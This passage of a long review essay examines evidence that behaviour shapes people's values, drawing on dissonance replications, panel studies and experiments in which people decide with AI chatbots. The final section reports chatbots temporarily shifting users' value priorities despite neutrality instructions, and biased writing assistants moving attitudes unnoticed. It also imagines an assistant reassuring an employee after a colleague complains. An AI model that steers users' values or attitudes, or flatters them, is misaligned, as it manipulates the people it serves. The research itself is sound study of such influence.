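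Earlier researchers often discarded participants who refused to write or who argued for the wrong side, sometimes about a fifth of a group. Those who refuse probably have the firmest views, so discarding them makes a group look more persuadable than it is, a problem similar to the one in free-choice studies. Vaidis and colleagues avoided this by keeping all these participants in the main analysis. The results were much the same when they repeated the analysis without them.

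Critics replied that the choice manipulation had been too weak. Students who were told to write the essay rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible for it. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team accept that students in this condition felt less free in most earlier studies. But they add that in nine others these students felt freer than in the replication, and researchers still took those studies as support for dissonance theory.

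Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer while arguing for the fee rise ended up more favourable to it. This fits dissonance theory, but students were not randomly assigned to feel more or less free. As Sleegers and colleagues note, students who were firmly against higher fees may have felt less free while arguing for them and been less willing to change their minds. I think the weak manipulation is therefore only a possible explanation.

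Small samples are a better reason to doubt the earlier findings. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments. Most had fewer than 25 people per group, and none were preregistered, meaning that no researchers had publicly committed to their plans in advance. The list includes the experiment by Fazio, Zanna and Cooper that separated the cases explained by dissonance from those explained by self-perception. It had 48 participants in six groups, or eight per group, so that distinction needs much better evidence.

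Enisman and colleagues' free-choice meta-analysis also warrants some caution, because its 43 studies averaged 51 participants each. Meta-analyses of induced compliance had also found sizeable effects by combining small studies, but a very large study then did not find the effect of choice. The free-choice estimate comes from better-controlled designs, but a replication across many laboratories would be a stronger test.

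### Why writing the essay changed attitudes

Dissonance and self-perception both predict more change when people act freely, so neither easily explains why choice had no effect. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that inconsistency alone may produce dissonance, whether or not people feel free. In support of this, students who argued for the rise felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than students who wrote about other policies. Vaidis and colleagues also take this discomfort as evidence against self-perception, because self-perception doesn't involve discomfort.

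But the discomfort may have accompanied the change without causing it. Among students who freely argued for the fee rise, those who felt worse were *less* favourable to it afterwards, and differences in discomfort did not explain the effect of the essay. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of feelings. The most uncomfortable students may also have been the ones most opposed to higher fees.

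Another explanation is self-persuasion. A student who spends five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees may find one she hadn't considered, such as smaller classes, and be slightly persuaded by it. Self-persuasion requires neither free choice nor discomfort. It fits the results at least as well as dissonance does, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

If self-persuasion is responsible, forwarding a question to an assistant should do little to change the attitudes of the employee in the accounts department, because she doesn't have to argue for anything. Writing a memo to persuade her colleagues to use the assistant might change her attitudes more, even if her manager ordered her to write it.

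Evidence from outside the laboratory may help us understand the effects of acts that are longer and more demanding than writing an essay. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the debate about the replication, discusses studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. Conscription is useful as evidence because the conscripts didn't choose it. But it also brings new companions, orders and dangers, any of which could change a person's views.

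### Bringing a value to mind

Experiments on values have more often tested how values affect behaviour than the reverse. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) used priming to bring a value to mind, then observed what people did, to test whether the prime would also suppress behaviour that serves values on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle.

In one experiment, people primed with achievement values did better at a puzzle but gave the experimenter less help, while people primed with benevolence values did the reverse. Across two other experiments, security primes made people clean more and show less curiosity, and self-direction primes had the opposite effects. So bringing one value to mind seems to reduce behaviour that serves the opposing value, even if nobody has mentioned that opposing value.

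Earlier priming studies could not show this, because they measured only behaviour that matched the prime. Maio and colleagues describe one in which people primed with helpfulness were more likely to help an experimenter after a small accident, but only if helping was easy. Similarly, an employee who has just read a poster about teamwork might answer a quick question herself but forward a difficult one to an AI assistant.

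Other researchers have combined priming with measures of people's existing values. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tao and Au had 257 students divide a reward between themselves and someone else. Students who ranked benevolence and universalism high gave more away, and those who ranked power and achievement high gave less. These links were stronger when the researchers had first prompted students to think about values or about themselves. In a similar experiment with 81 students, Sagiv and colleagues made values more salient before a game about giving to charity, and concluded that the students' values had influenced what they gave.

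These experiments support the idea that values affect behaviour, at least for a few minutes. They don't show that priming changed anyone's lasting values. The priming results need the same caution as the older dissonance studies, and large preregistered replications would make them more convincing.

### Trying to change a value

Maio and colleagues also tried to change values directly, using Rokeach's method of giving people feedback that makes them dissatisfied with their own priorities. Other researchers had shown that people then rate the value on which they were told they fall short as more important. Maio and colleagues wanted to know what happens to values not covered by the feedback.

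Participants rated a wide range of values before and after feedback aimed at one of the four groups in Schwartz's circle. Other values in the targeted group became more important to them, values in the opposing group became less important, and the rest stayed about the same. If the feedback promoted equality, for instance, people should also care more about world peace and less about wealth, while their view of politeness should not change. This pattern makes it less likely that participants were just repeating the value they had read about.

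The result suggests that anything that made achievement matter more to the employee could make benevolence matter less to her, even if no one criticised helpfulness. But feedback changed people's values in this experiment, and the participants did not spend a month acting on a value before rating it again.

The same limitation applies to much of the wider literature. Russo and colleagues group the 25 experiments they review by the theories behind them. Some of these theories concern the effect of asking people for their reasons, and others the effect of reminding them of death or of a secure relationship. Of these theories, only Bardi and Goodwin's gives a person's own behaviour a clear role in changing values.

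The kindness exercise described earlier is one of the few experiments with a long follow-up. It comes closest to testing an action, because participants recalled their own kind acts. But the same session also included reading and a persuasive essay, so nobody can tell which part changed their values. Remembering a kind act is also different from doing a new one.

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) calls the experimental evidence that interventions can change values "preliminary". That seems right. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that adults' values are fixed, but it gives little indication of whether ordinary routines change them.

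A direct test would assign people to routines at random. For example, a company could have half of a group of willing employees answer colleagues' questions themselves for three months, while the other half pass the questions to an AI assistant. Both halves would need the same targets and total workload. Researchers would measure everyone's values at the start, at the end and some months later, and would also observe whether people helped others in settings that didn't involve the assistant.

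Employees in this test might still guess its purpose and give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In Vaidis and colleagues' replication, 411 of the 4,898 students worked out the purpose of a session that lasted less than an afternoon, and these employees would have three months. It would help to compare them with employees who used the assistant for an unrelated task, and to collect reports from colleagues who didn't know who was in which group.

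### When a good deed excuses a lapse

Acting on a value might strengthen it, but it might also make someone less likely to act on it the next time. Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel entitled to behave less well afterwards. For example, the employee might stay late on Monday to train a new colleague and then forward every question to the assistant on Tuesday because she feels she has done her share.

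A person who helps someone on Monday may conclude that she must care about helping (self-perception) or that she has nothing left to prove (licensing). Which of these happens may depend on whether she sees the help as a sign of what she is like or as partly meeting an obligation.

Licensing doesn't require any change in values. The employee may care about her colleagues as much on Tuesday as she did on Monday, and her concern for them may be the reason she keeps count of her good deeds. An experiment that measures only the next act therefore can't distinguish licensing from a weakened value. To do so, an experiment would have to measure the value separately and continue long enough to see whether she helps again on Wednesday.

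Licensing matters to the claim that values and behaviour change each other because it would make behaviour swing back and forth, while a value that grew with each act would push behaviour steadily in one direction. If both happened, an hour-long experiment might detect the lapse after a good act but miss the slower change. Daily records over several weeks would be more informative than a single pair of acts.

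### From preferences and attitudes to values

The free-choice experiments support the claim that an act can change what a person likes, and the essay experiment supports the claim that it can change an opinion. Neither effect size can be applied directly to values. A preference for one art print over another has few consequences, so a person can revise it without revising anything else. But benevolence affects how someone treats her friends, chooses her work and judges other people, which all give her reasons to keep it.

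The tuition fee result is the more useful comparison because Vaidis and colleagues chose a topic that mattered to students and on which most of them agreed. Arguing for the other side still moved their opinion by only half a point and left them firmly opposed. A single act of similar weight probably wouldn't change a value more than that, and might well change it less. However, a value that someone has never thought about could be easier to change than an opinion about tuition fees.

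Timing is another obstacle. Vaidis and colleagues asked for students' opinions straight after the essay, and Chen and Risen's students ranked the prints again in the same session, so those results could reflect what was on people's minds at the time. In the toy experiment, children still liked the forbidden toy less several weeks later, which shows that an effect on a preference can last, but the experiment tested only children and a single toy.

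Repetition is harder to judge because it could make the effect larger or smaller. An employee who forwards a dozen questions every working day will have forwarded about 1,500 in six months. If each act had the same effect as the essay and the effects added up, sixteen acts would move someone from one end of a nine-point scale to the other. People's values plainly don't move like that, so either most of the effect of each act must fade or later acts must add much less than the first ones did. An experiment lasting an hour can't measure how much of the effect is left after months of repetition.

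## Panel studies that follow people over time

Panel studies can show more about repeated behaviour than a single laboratory session, because researchers question the same people several times over months or years. But the researchers do not assign the behaviour, so they have to infer from the order of events whether it changed people's values.

### How a cross-lagged model works

These studies usually use a cross-lagged model, which tests whether one variable predicts a second variable later, after controlling for the second variable's own past. Suppose two employees both score 4 out of 6 on benevolence in January. One answers most of her colleagues' questions herself, and the other forwards most of them to an AI assistant. In July the first scores 4.2 and the second 3.8. Their January benevolence scores can't explain this difference, because they were the same, but their January behaviour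 might.

The model makes this comparison across a whole sample, using two equations:

- later value = a × earlier value + b × earlier behaviour + error
- later behaviour = c × earlier behaviour + d × earlier value + error

The numbers a and c reflect the rank-order stability of the value and the behaviour, respectively. b is the estimated effect of the behaviour on the value, and d is the estimated effect of the value on the behaviour. Researchers usually express all four in standard deviations. If b is 0.20, someone whose behaviour is one standard deviation above average will later score 0.20 standard deviations higher on the value than someone with average behaviour and the same earlier value score.

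### Italian pupils over six months

Vecchione, Döring and colleagues (2015), in *Reciprocal relations across time between basic values and value-expressive behaviors*, applied this model to 310 pupils, aged about 11, at four Italian schools. The pupils filled in two questionnaires in December, March and June of one school year. One was a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The other listed 16 actions, such as lending things to friends, obeying rules and working hard for the best grades. The pupils estimated how often they had done each action in the past three weeks, out of the times they had the chance.

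A model in which values and behaviour affected each other fitted the answers better than a model with an effect in only one direction. The table shows how strongly each group of values predicted the matching behaviour three months later, and how strongly the behaviour predicted the values. Asterisks mark estimates that were statistically significant at the usual threshold.

| Group of values | Value to behaviour, Dec–Mar | Value to behaviour, Mar–Jun | Behaviour to value, Dec–Mar | Behaviour to value, Mar–Jun |
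|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.27* | 0.18* | 0.22* | 0.15* |
| Conservation | 0.36* | 0.28* | 0.14* | 0.23* |
| Self-enhancement | 0.19* | 0.05 | 0.15* | 0.02 |
| Openness to change | 0.15* | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The value-to-behaviour estimates average 0.18. The behaviour-to-value estimates average 0.13, and Vecchione and colleagues reasonably describe them as "slightly weaker and less consistent". For self-enhancement and openness to change, neither effect was clear after March.

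A few effects also linked values and behaviour on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Pupils who did more for others in December valued success and status slightly less in March (−0.09), and pupils who valued success and status more in December did less for others in March (−0.20).

These estimates are modest. A child who was one standard deviation above average in helping others in December would score about a fifth of a point higher on a six-point scale of self-transcendence in March than an average helper who started with the same values. The estimates also concern the children's positions relative to one another, and average scores hardly changed during the year.

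Vecchione and colleagues can only speculate about why behaviour predicted values. They mention dissonance, but also suggest that a child who falls while skating and finds that her kneepads protected her may come to care more about safety, which would be a case of rewarding experience. The questionnaires didn't cover what the children felt or concluded after acting, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

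### Swiss children and their teachers

The Italian pupils reported both their values and their behaviour. Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, avoided this by having teachers report the behaviour. The study followed about 1,280 Swiss children in 96 classes through the first two years of primary school, with four rounds of questionnaires three to four months apart.

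The children were nearly seven on average, too young for written descriptions of values, so they sorted 20 pictures of a character doing things like helping someone or winning, from "very important" to "not at all important". Each child's class teacher, who stayed the same throughout, rated the child on 11 statements, such as "Obeys the rules in class". Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues paired each group of values with one kind of classroom behaviour.

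| Value and matching behaviour | Behaviour to later value | Value to later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement and achievement-oriented behaviour | 0.09* | 0.08* |
| Self-transcendence and supportive behaviour | 0.05* | 0.06* |
| Openness to change and learning-oriented behaviour | 0.08* | 0.04* |
| Conservation and disciplined behaviour | 0.05* | 0.05 |

These estimates are in points on five-point scales. A child whose teacher rated her one point more achievement-oriented than a classmate would score 0.09 points higher on self-enhancement at the next round. The two scales vary by similar amounts, so a difference of one standard deviation in the teacher's rating also corresponds to a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations in self-enhancement.

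The effects of values and behaviour on each other look about equal in this sample. Behaviour significantly predicted values in all four pairs, and values significantly predicted behaviour in three. In the fourth pair, the estimated effect of conservation values on disciplined behaviour was 0.05, as large as two of the significant effects of behaviour on values, but it missed significance because it was less precise.

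Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues expected behaviour to matter more at this age because young children think of values in terms of concrete acts. Their results leave this open. The Italian pupils were four years older and showed a somewhat stronger effect of values on behaviour, but the two studies also differed in their questionnaires, their statistics and who reported the behaviour.

On average, self-enhancement became much less important to the children over the four rounds, falling from −0.38 to −0.79 on a scale where 0 is each child's own average. Yet teachers rated the children as slightly more achievement-oriented over the same period, so less competitive behaviour can't explain the fall. Behaviour might still influence which children value success more than their classmates do, while something else, such as growing up, lowers the score for nearly everyone.

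### Aggression in adolescents

Several studies of adolescents have tested whether values and aggression, which usually goes with high self-enhancement and low self-transcendence, affect each other. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues summarise two of them. In Israel, Benish-Weisman (2015) found that adolescents whose aggression declined went on to give self-transcendence more priority. Values also predicted later aggression in that study, and more strongly than aggression predicted later values. In Italy, Aquilar, Bacchini and Affuso (2018) found that aggressive behaviour predicted a later decline in both self-transcendence and conservation values.

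Ohana and colleagues studied adolescents who had moved to Israel from the former Soviet Union within the previous five years. When the adolescents reported their own aggression, the more aggressive ones later showed larger increases in self-enhancement (0.34 to 0.47 standard deviations) and openness to change (0.23 to 0.33), and larger decreases in self-transcendence (−0.31 to −0.38) and, less certainly, in conservation. None of the four groups of values predicted a change in aggression.

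One possible reason is that circumstances influenced these adolescents' behaviour more than their values did. Ohana and colleagues suggest that aggression may be a way of coping with rejection by Israeli-born classmates. If so, the study is in one respect a better test of the behaviour-to-value effect, because the adolescents' values had less influence on who became aggressive. But rejection might also make someone care more about status and less about other people, even if they never became aggressive. The sample was also small, and 55 of the 180 families had dropped out by the last round, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of values on aggression.

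The parents' reports give a weaker result. Adolescents whose parents rated them as more aggressive later valued self-enhancement more (0.25 to 0.30), but the parents' ratings predicted no change in the other three groups of values. Parents and adolescents hardly agreed about who was aggressive (their reports correlated at 0.02 in the first round). The adolescents' answers may still be accurate, because the two questionnaires covered somewhat different acts and a parent may never hear about a rumour spread at school. But most of the evidence in this study comes from adolescents describing their own values as well as their own behaviour.

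### Adults

There is much less evidence on adults. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, questioned 187 Italians in July 2020, when infections were low, and again about 100 days later, when infections were near a peak. People whose conservation values had risen reported more behaviour that expresses those values, such as taking special steps to avoid illness. The same was true of openness to change, but not of self-enhancement or self-transcendence.

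Vecchione's study can't test whether behaviour changes values, because it measured behaviour only in the second round. It is also weak evidence that values affect behaviour, because participants reported what they had done during the previous three months, the same months when their values changed. Someone may have started wearing a mask in September because shops required it, and come to care more about safety by November. Vecchione acknowledges that the behaviour could have come first.

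A much longer Dutch study measured attitudes instead of behaviour. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) covers 1,044 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. It reports that changes in values predicted changes in attitudes towards marriage, income equality, euthanasia and foreigners, and vice versa. The effects were small in both directions, but values generally influenced attitudes more than attitudes influenced values. Most of the effects involved marriage and income equality.

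The Dutch result makes it more plausible that something narrower than a value, such as an attitude to marriage, can change a value. However, someone can become more favourable to marriage without marrying, so the result is not a substitute for evidence about behaviour.

Other researchers have studied adults before and after major events. Vecchione describes an Australian study in which conservation values rose after the pandemic began and fell back slightly by the end of 2020. Openness to change fell and then returned to its earlier level. Lockdowns had forced people into cautious routines, so this looks a little like an effect of behaviour on values that wore off. But the changes were larger among people who worried more about infection, and fear could have changed their values regardless of their routines.

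Researchers have also found changes in adults' values after they migrate or have children. The same problem arises in these cases, because both bring much more than new routines.

### How stable values are

When people hold a value firmly, there is little change in it for behaviour to explain. Estimates of rank-order stability therefore limit how large an effect behaviour can have on values over a given period.

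The table gives correlations between two measurements of the same value, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, by Smallenbroek and Stanciu, reports averages from earlier studies for intervals of six weeks and of one to two years. Vecchione and colleagues supply figures for French adults and for children. For *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025), Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues questioned 465 high-school students four times over three years.

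| People | Time between measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, average of earlier studies | Six weeks | 0.75 |
| Italian adults during the pandemic | About 100 days | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Adults, average of earlier studies | One to two years | 0.56 |
| French adults | Two years | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| Italian pupils aged about 11 | Three months | 0.63 on average |
| Children in an earlier study | Two years | 0.34 to 0.43 |
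| High-school students | Three years | 0.30 to 0.56 |

Some of the apparent change is measurement error. Adults' values probably change little in six weeks, so the 0.75 mostly reflects how consistently people answer the questionnaire. If 0.75 is roughly the highest correlation the questionnaire allows, the 0.56 after one to two years corresponds to a true correlation of 0.56 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.75. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that adults' values are more stable than the raw correlations imply and still change noticeably within two years.

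Smallenbroek and Stanciu's own data support this. They analysed 11 years of answers from 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 and found that values kept changing into late adulthood, though faster at younger ages. They also warn that people who stay in such a survey for a decade may differ from those who leave, for instance by caring more about contributing to society. That warning also applies to the Dutch study of attitudes.

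Young children's values, by contrast, are very unstable. Vecchione and colleagues cite a study of children who were seven at the start, whose values had a two-year stability close to zero. The Swiss children were about that age, so their values were probably still forming. The effect of behaviour on their values may therefore be weak evidence of how behaviour affects the values of an accountant who has cared about helping people for thirty years.

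People of the same age also differ in how much their values change. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 samples totalling 7,126 children and adolescents. Those whose values fitted the usual circle poorly at the start, for example because they ranked two opposing values high, changed more afterwards. This could mean that conflict between values leads people to revise them, even without a change in behaviour. It could also mean that some children answered carelessly, since random answers will look both incoherent and changeable.

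### When stable differences look like influence

The main objection to cross-lagged models is that lasting differences between people can look like influence over time. Hamaker and colleagues set out this problem in 2015. The problem resembles the artefact in the free-choice experiments, where a choice revealed a preference that was not reflected in the first rating. A kind child who happens to score low on a values questionnaire in December will probably score higher in March. Her helpful behaviour in December will seem to predict the rise, although neither her values nor her kindness changed.

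The Italian results show how serious this can be. Once Vecchione and colleagues had adjusted for how each child used the rating scale, the average correlation between two measurements three months apart was 0.63 for values and 0.48 for behaviour. Values and matching behaviour at the same time correlated at 0.37. Suppose that these figures came entirely from lasting differences between children plus random variation at each round, with no influence in either direction. Behaviour in December would then correlate with values in March at 0.37 as well, and the standard formula for a regression with two predictors gives:

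- behaviour to value: (0.37 − 0.63 × 0.37) ÷ (1 − 0.37²) = 0.16
- value to behaviour: (0.37 − 0.48 × 0.37) ÷ (1 − 0.37²) = 0.22

Vecchione and colleagues found averages of 0.13 and 0.18, so stable differences alone could produce effects of about the right size in both directions. They could also make the value-to-behaviour effect look stronger, because the behaviour scores were less stable and left more for other variables to predict. The calculation simplifies the published model, which also included opposing values and used unadjusted scores. Values and behaviour may still have influenced each other, but the calculation shows that this pattern of results is weak evidence that they did.

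If each round of values depended only on the round before, a three-month correlation of 0.63 would imply a six-month correlation of 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40. The actual correlation between December and June averaged about 0.60. Either something that lasted all year kept the pupils' ranking on these values stable, or measurement error made the three-month correlations too low. In either case, an ordinary cross-lagged model is likely to overstate the effects.

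Hamaker and colleagues' remedy is the random-intercept cross-lagged model, which splits each score into the person's usual level and their departure from it in that round, then tests for influence only among the departures. For the employee, the model tests whether she values helping more than usual after a month in which she answers more questions herself than usual. How much she values helping compared with her colleagues no longer affects the answer.

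Among the studies here that test for influence in both directions, only the Dutch study of attitudes used this model. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues compared each child's behaviour with the class average, not with the child's own average. This removes differences between classes, but not the difference between a child who is always supportive and one who never is. Their model gives each child its own starting level and rate of change, which helps, but it assumes that these are unrelated to the child's behaviour. If supportive children already care more about others when they start school, the estimated effect of behaviour will include part of that difference.

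Ohana and colleagues considered the random-intercept model but chose one that estimates the change between rounds directly. They used each adolescent's level of aggression to predict the next change in values. The result shows that the values of more aggressive adolescents moved in a particular direction, but not that an adolescent's values moved after he became more aggressive than usual.

| Study | Behaviour measured | Who reported the behaviour | Influence separated from stable differences |
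|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues, Italian pupils | In all three rounds | The children | No |
| Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues, Swiss children | In all four rounds | Teachers | Only in part |
| Ohana and colleagues, immigrant adolescents | In all four rounds | Adolescents and parents | No |
| Vecchione, Italian adults | In the second round only | The participants | No |
| *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values*, Dutch adults and adolescents | No, attitudes only | – | Yes |

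The random-intercept model can also miss slow change. If years of helping have made someone care more about others, that increase is now part of her usual level, which the model separates from the effects it estimates. A null result would therefore rule out short-term influence around a person's usual level, but not slow influence over a decade. The model would still be the better starting point for studying an employee's first year with an AI assistant, if researchers measured her values several times before she began using it.

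### Third causes

Even when a model separates out stable differences between people, a third cause that changes over time, such as a person's friends, can make values and behaviour appear to influence each other. Benish-Weisman, Oreg and Berson, in *The Contribution of Peer Values to Children’s Values and Behavior*, studied 15,008 children in grades 3 to 9 and found that the values of a child's peers predicted that the same values would strengthen in the child. For most values, this was also linked to the child's behaviour. A boy who joins a competitive group of friends might start competing in October and care more about winning by January, both because of his friends.

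Parents can have a similar effect. Vecchione and colleagues describe a study in which parents encouraged boys to take risks at the playground and discouraged girls from doing so, regardless of the child's ability. Taking those risks might lead a boy to value excitement, but his parents' encouragement might also have that effect.

For adults, a change in finances could also affect both values and behaviour. In Vecchione's pandemic study, the 44 people whose finances had worsened were more likely to give conservation values more importance (0.18 standard deviations). People who lose income also go out less and plan more carefully. A researcher who measured only behaviour and values could easily conclude that careful habits had made people value security.

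When an employer introduces new targets along with an AI assistant, comparing employees with their own past doesn't separate the effects of the two. Researchers would need to measure such changes, or introduce the assistant at different times in otherwise similar offices.

### Shared measurement

When the same person reports both values and behaviour, a habit such as giving everything high ratings can create a link between them. Vecchione and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain their lagged effects, because the measurements were three months apart. But a child who has this habit in December will probably still have it in March.

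In the Italian study's December data, conservation values and behaviour correlated at only 0.15 after the researchers subtracted each child's average answer, compared with 0.54 in the unadjusted scores they used for the cross-lagged model. Some of the extra correlation may be real, since a child can care a lot about many things and also do a lot of them. Even so, the study's large effects for conservation deserve less confidence than they first seem to.

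Teachers' ratings avoid this problem, and the Swiss study still found effects in both directions, which is the best reason to think shared measurement can't explain all such findings. However, a teacher forms a general impression of a child, and Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues accept that the teachers' ratings resemble a measure of a trait. If "supportive" on the form means "a kind child", the ratings are weak evidence of what happens to a child's values when her actions change. Counts of particular actions would be more useful. In an office, a log of which questions an employee answered herself could provide these counts.

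### The time between rounds

The size of a cross-lagged effect depends on the time between measurements. If a week of delegating lowers the employee's concern for helping but the change fades within a fortnight, a questionnaire every three months will miss nearly all of it. If the change takes three years to build up, a study lasting six months will miss most of it. An effect of 0.15 over three months and one of 0.34 over six can't be compared directly, and neither can simply be scaled up to a year in a model of one person's values.

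The Italian data suggest that three months may be too long a gap between measurements. After controlling for the December scores, self-transcendence values and behaviour in March still correlated at 0.42, which is larger than any lagged effect in the study. Values and behaviour may have influenced each other within the three months, or something else may have affected both, such as a new friendship or how the child happened to answer that day. The study can't show whether values or behaviour changed first.

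These studies don't show what happens to a value after the behaviour stops. Vecchione and colleagues call for longer intervals to find out whether the effects persist or decay. Researchers would learn most about value drift from someone who delegates questions to an AI for a year and then goes back to answering them herself, if they measured her values before, during and well after that year.

### The BeValue project

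BeValue, a project funded by the European Research Council, aims to test the behaviour-to-value effect directly. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes it as the first systematic assessment of how behaviour influences values. It focuses mainly on adolescents and has six parts:

- field experiments on whether changes in prosocial or environmental behaviour lead to changes in values
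- experiments with apps and virtual reality on the thoughts and feelings involved
- a longitudinal survey
- a school programme that encourages environmentally friendly behaviour and then tracks values
- a diary study of short-term changes, including how parents explain their children's behaviour
- an analysis of language on social media, to see whether people's behaviour there predicts their later values

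The field experiments and the school programme could be especially valuable because the prompt to behave differently would come from outside the adolescent. The diary study could detect changes that appear and fade between questionnaires given months apart.

The project has published little so far on its central question. As of December 2025, CORDIS's *From Behavior to Values* page listed two articles, both from 2024. One is about how peers contribute to adolescents' values, and the other proposes five criteria for judging how mature children's values are. The page did not yet list results from the field experiments, the school programme or the diary study.

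## Experiments in which people decide with an AI

An AI assistant can influence the loop between values and behaviour at four points. It can shift which values weigh most while someone is deciding. It can change what the person does, or act for them. It can offer a justification after they have acted. It can also learn from the record of what they did, which affects what it suggests later.

All four could happen to the employee in the accounts department in one week. On Monday she asks the assistant whether to stay late for a struggling colleague or finish her own invoices, and its questions are mostly about her deadlines. On Tuesday it answers the colleague for her. On Wednesday the colleague complains about being brushed off, and the assistant tells the employee she did nothing wrong. By Friday the software has enough examples of her forwarding questions that it offers to answer them all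 automatically.

Researchers have run experiments on each of these points, but usually on one at a time and within a single sitting. Most measured judgements, attitudes or behaviour, and only one of the experiments described below measured values.

### Which values weigh during a decision

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) tested, in a preregistered study, whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes which values matter most to people as they think through a decision. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas posted on Reddit, each of which set someone's own interests against their ties to other people. One poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Another, aged 23, provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had just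 signed a tenancy agreement two hours away. In the third dilemma, a stepfather wanted an 18-year-old to study law for the family's reputation.

After each piece of advice, participants answered 19 questions from the 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They never saw the same question twice, so they couldn't repeat an earlier answer.

Nobody used an AI for the first or last dilemma. For the second, three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing. Each discussion ended when the participant had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for any value. A control group of 50 instead read a fixed text that the researchers had made by combining answers from the same three models.

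The main outcome was a score for "personal focus", which sets the two groups of values that serve a person's own interests against the two that concern relations with others:

- personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

Each weight is the number of questions about that group of values. The researchers first subtracted each person's average answer, so zero means that the person values both sides equally. They then compared the change in each chatbot group with the change in the control group.

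Immediately after the second dilemma, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 points more with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 points more with Gemini (0.37). These differences are about as large as the effects of exercises designed to change people's values, although the chatbots had instructions not to promote any values.

Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift. Self-transcendence fell relative to the other values, but people's raw ratings of it hardly changed. The conversations therefore seem to have made success and status more prominent without making people care less about others.

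By the end of the third dilemma, after about six more minutes of work, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the shift was temporary. That is the most natural reading, but there is some room for doubt. About a third of the narrowing came from a rise in the control group rather than a fall in the chatbot groups. The chatbot groups' average values were also still more than half as far from their starting point as they had been right after the conversation. However, people who had only read a text drifted too, so the dilemmas or the questionnaires may have caused most of the remaining shift.

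The groups were also small. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about ±0.26 points on each comparison, so any one group could have kept half of the original shift without the study detecting it. At the end, but not before, people in the chatbot groups varied less than those in the control group in how strongly they ranked some values above others, although their rankings hadn't become more alike.

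The cause of the shift is unclear. People in the chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, and the extra thought might have had the same effect without an AI. A group that spent the same time making notes or talking to another person would help test this. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which earlier research had found in the output of commercial chatbots. But all three chatbots had the same instructions and opening question, so the experiment can't test that explanation.

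Participants reused words and ideas from their conversation with the chatbot when they wrote their advice, but those who reused more did not shift their values more. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict the shift either, so asking users whether they feel influenced probably wouldn't reveal it.

This is a temporary value shift, but it could have lasting consequences if a person makes a decision while it is in effect. Someone who accepts the job in another city during those few minutes will still live far from her partner's friends long after her priorities have returned to normal, and her new life may then change what she values. The study did not measure such decisions, because participants advised strangers and had nothing at stake.

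Other effects of short conversations last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot prompted to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. A judgement about one case may last because people remember their conclusion, whereas nobody in Rahman and colleagues' study was given a conclusion about which values matter.

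### Changing what the person does

An assistant can change what people do by taking part in it. In earlier experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe, people wrote about a disputed question with an assistant that researchers had set up to favour one side. Their text leaned towards that side, and so did the attitudes they reported afterwards. Most people didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it.

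In one of these experiments, the interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text. This suggests that writing with the suggestions has an effect beyond reading them, much as students became slightly more favourable to higher tuition fees after arguing for them. The result is some of the best evidence that an action influenced by an AI can change what a person thinks, but it covers attitudes to only one question.

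People also act differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, yet people often reject very unequal offers.

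*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes their method in more detail. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Some participants learned that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and saw a picture of a webcam beside each offer as a reminder. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did.

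People training the AI may have rejected unfair offers out of self-interest, because a fairer AI would offer them more later. In a second experiment with 339 people, the researchers told another group that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves. However, the researchers paid out only 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

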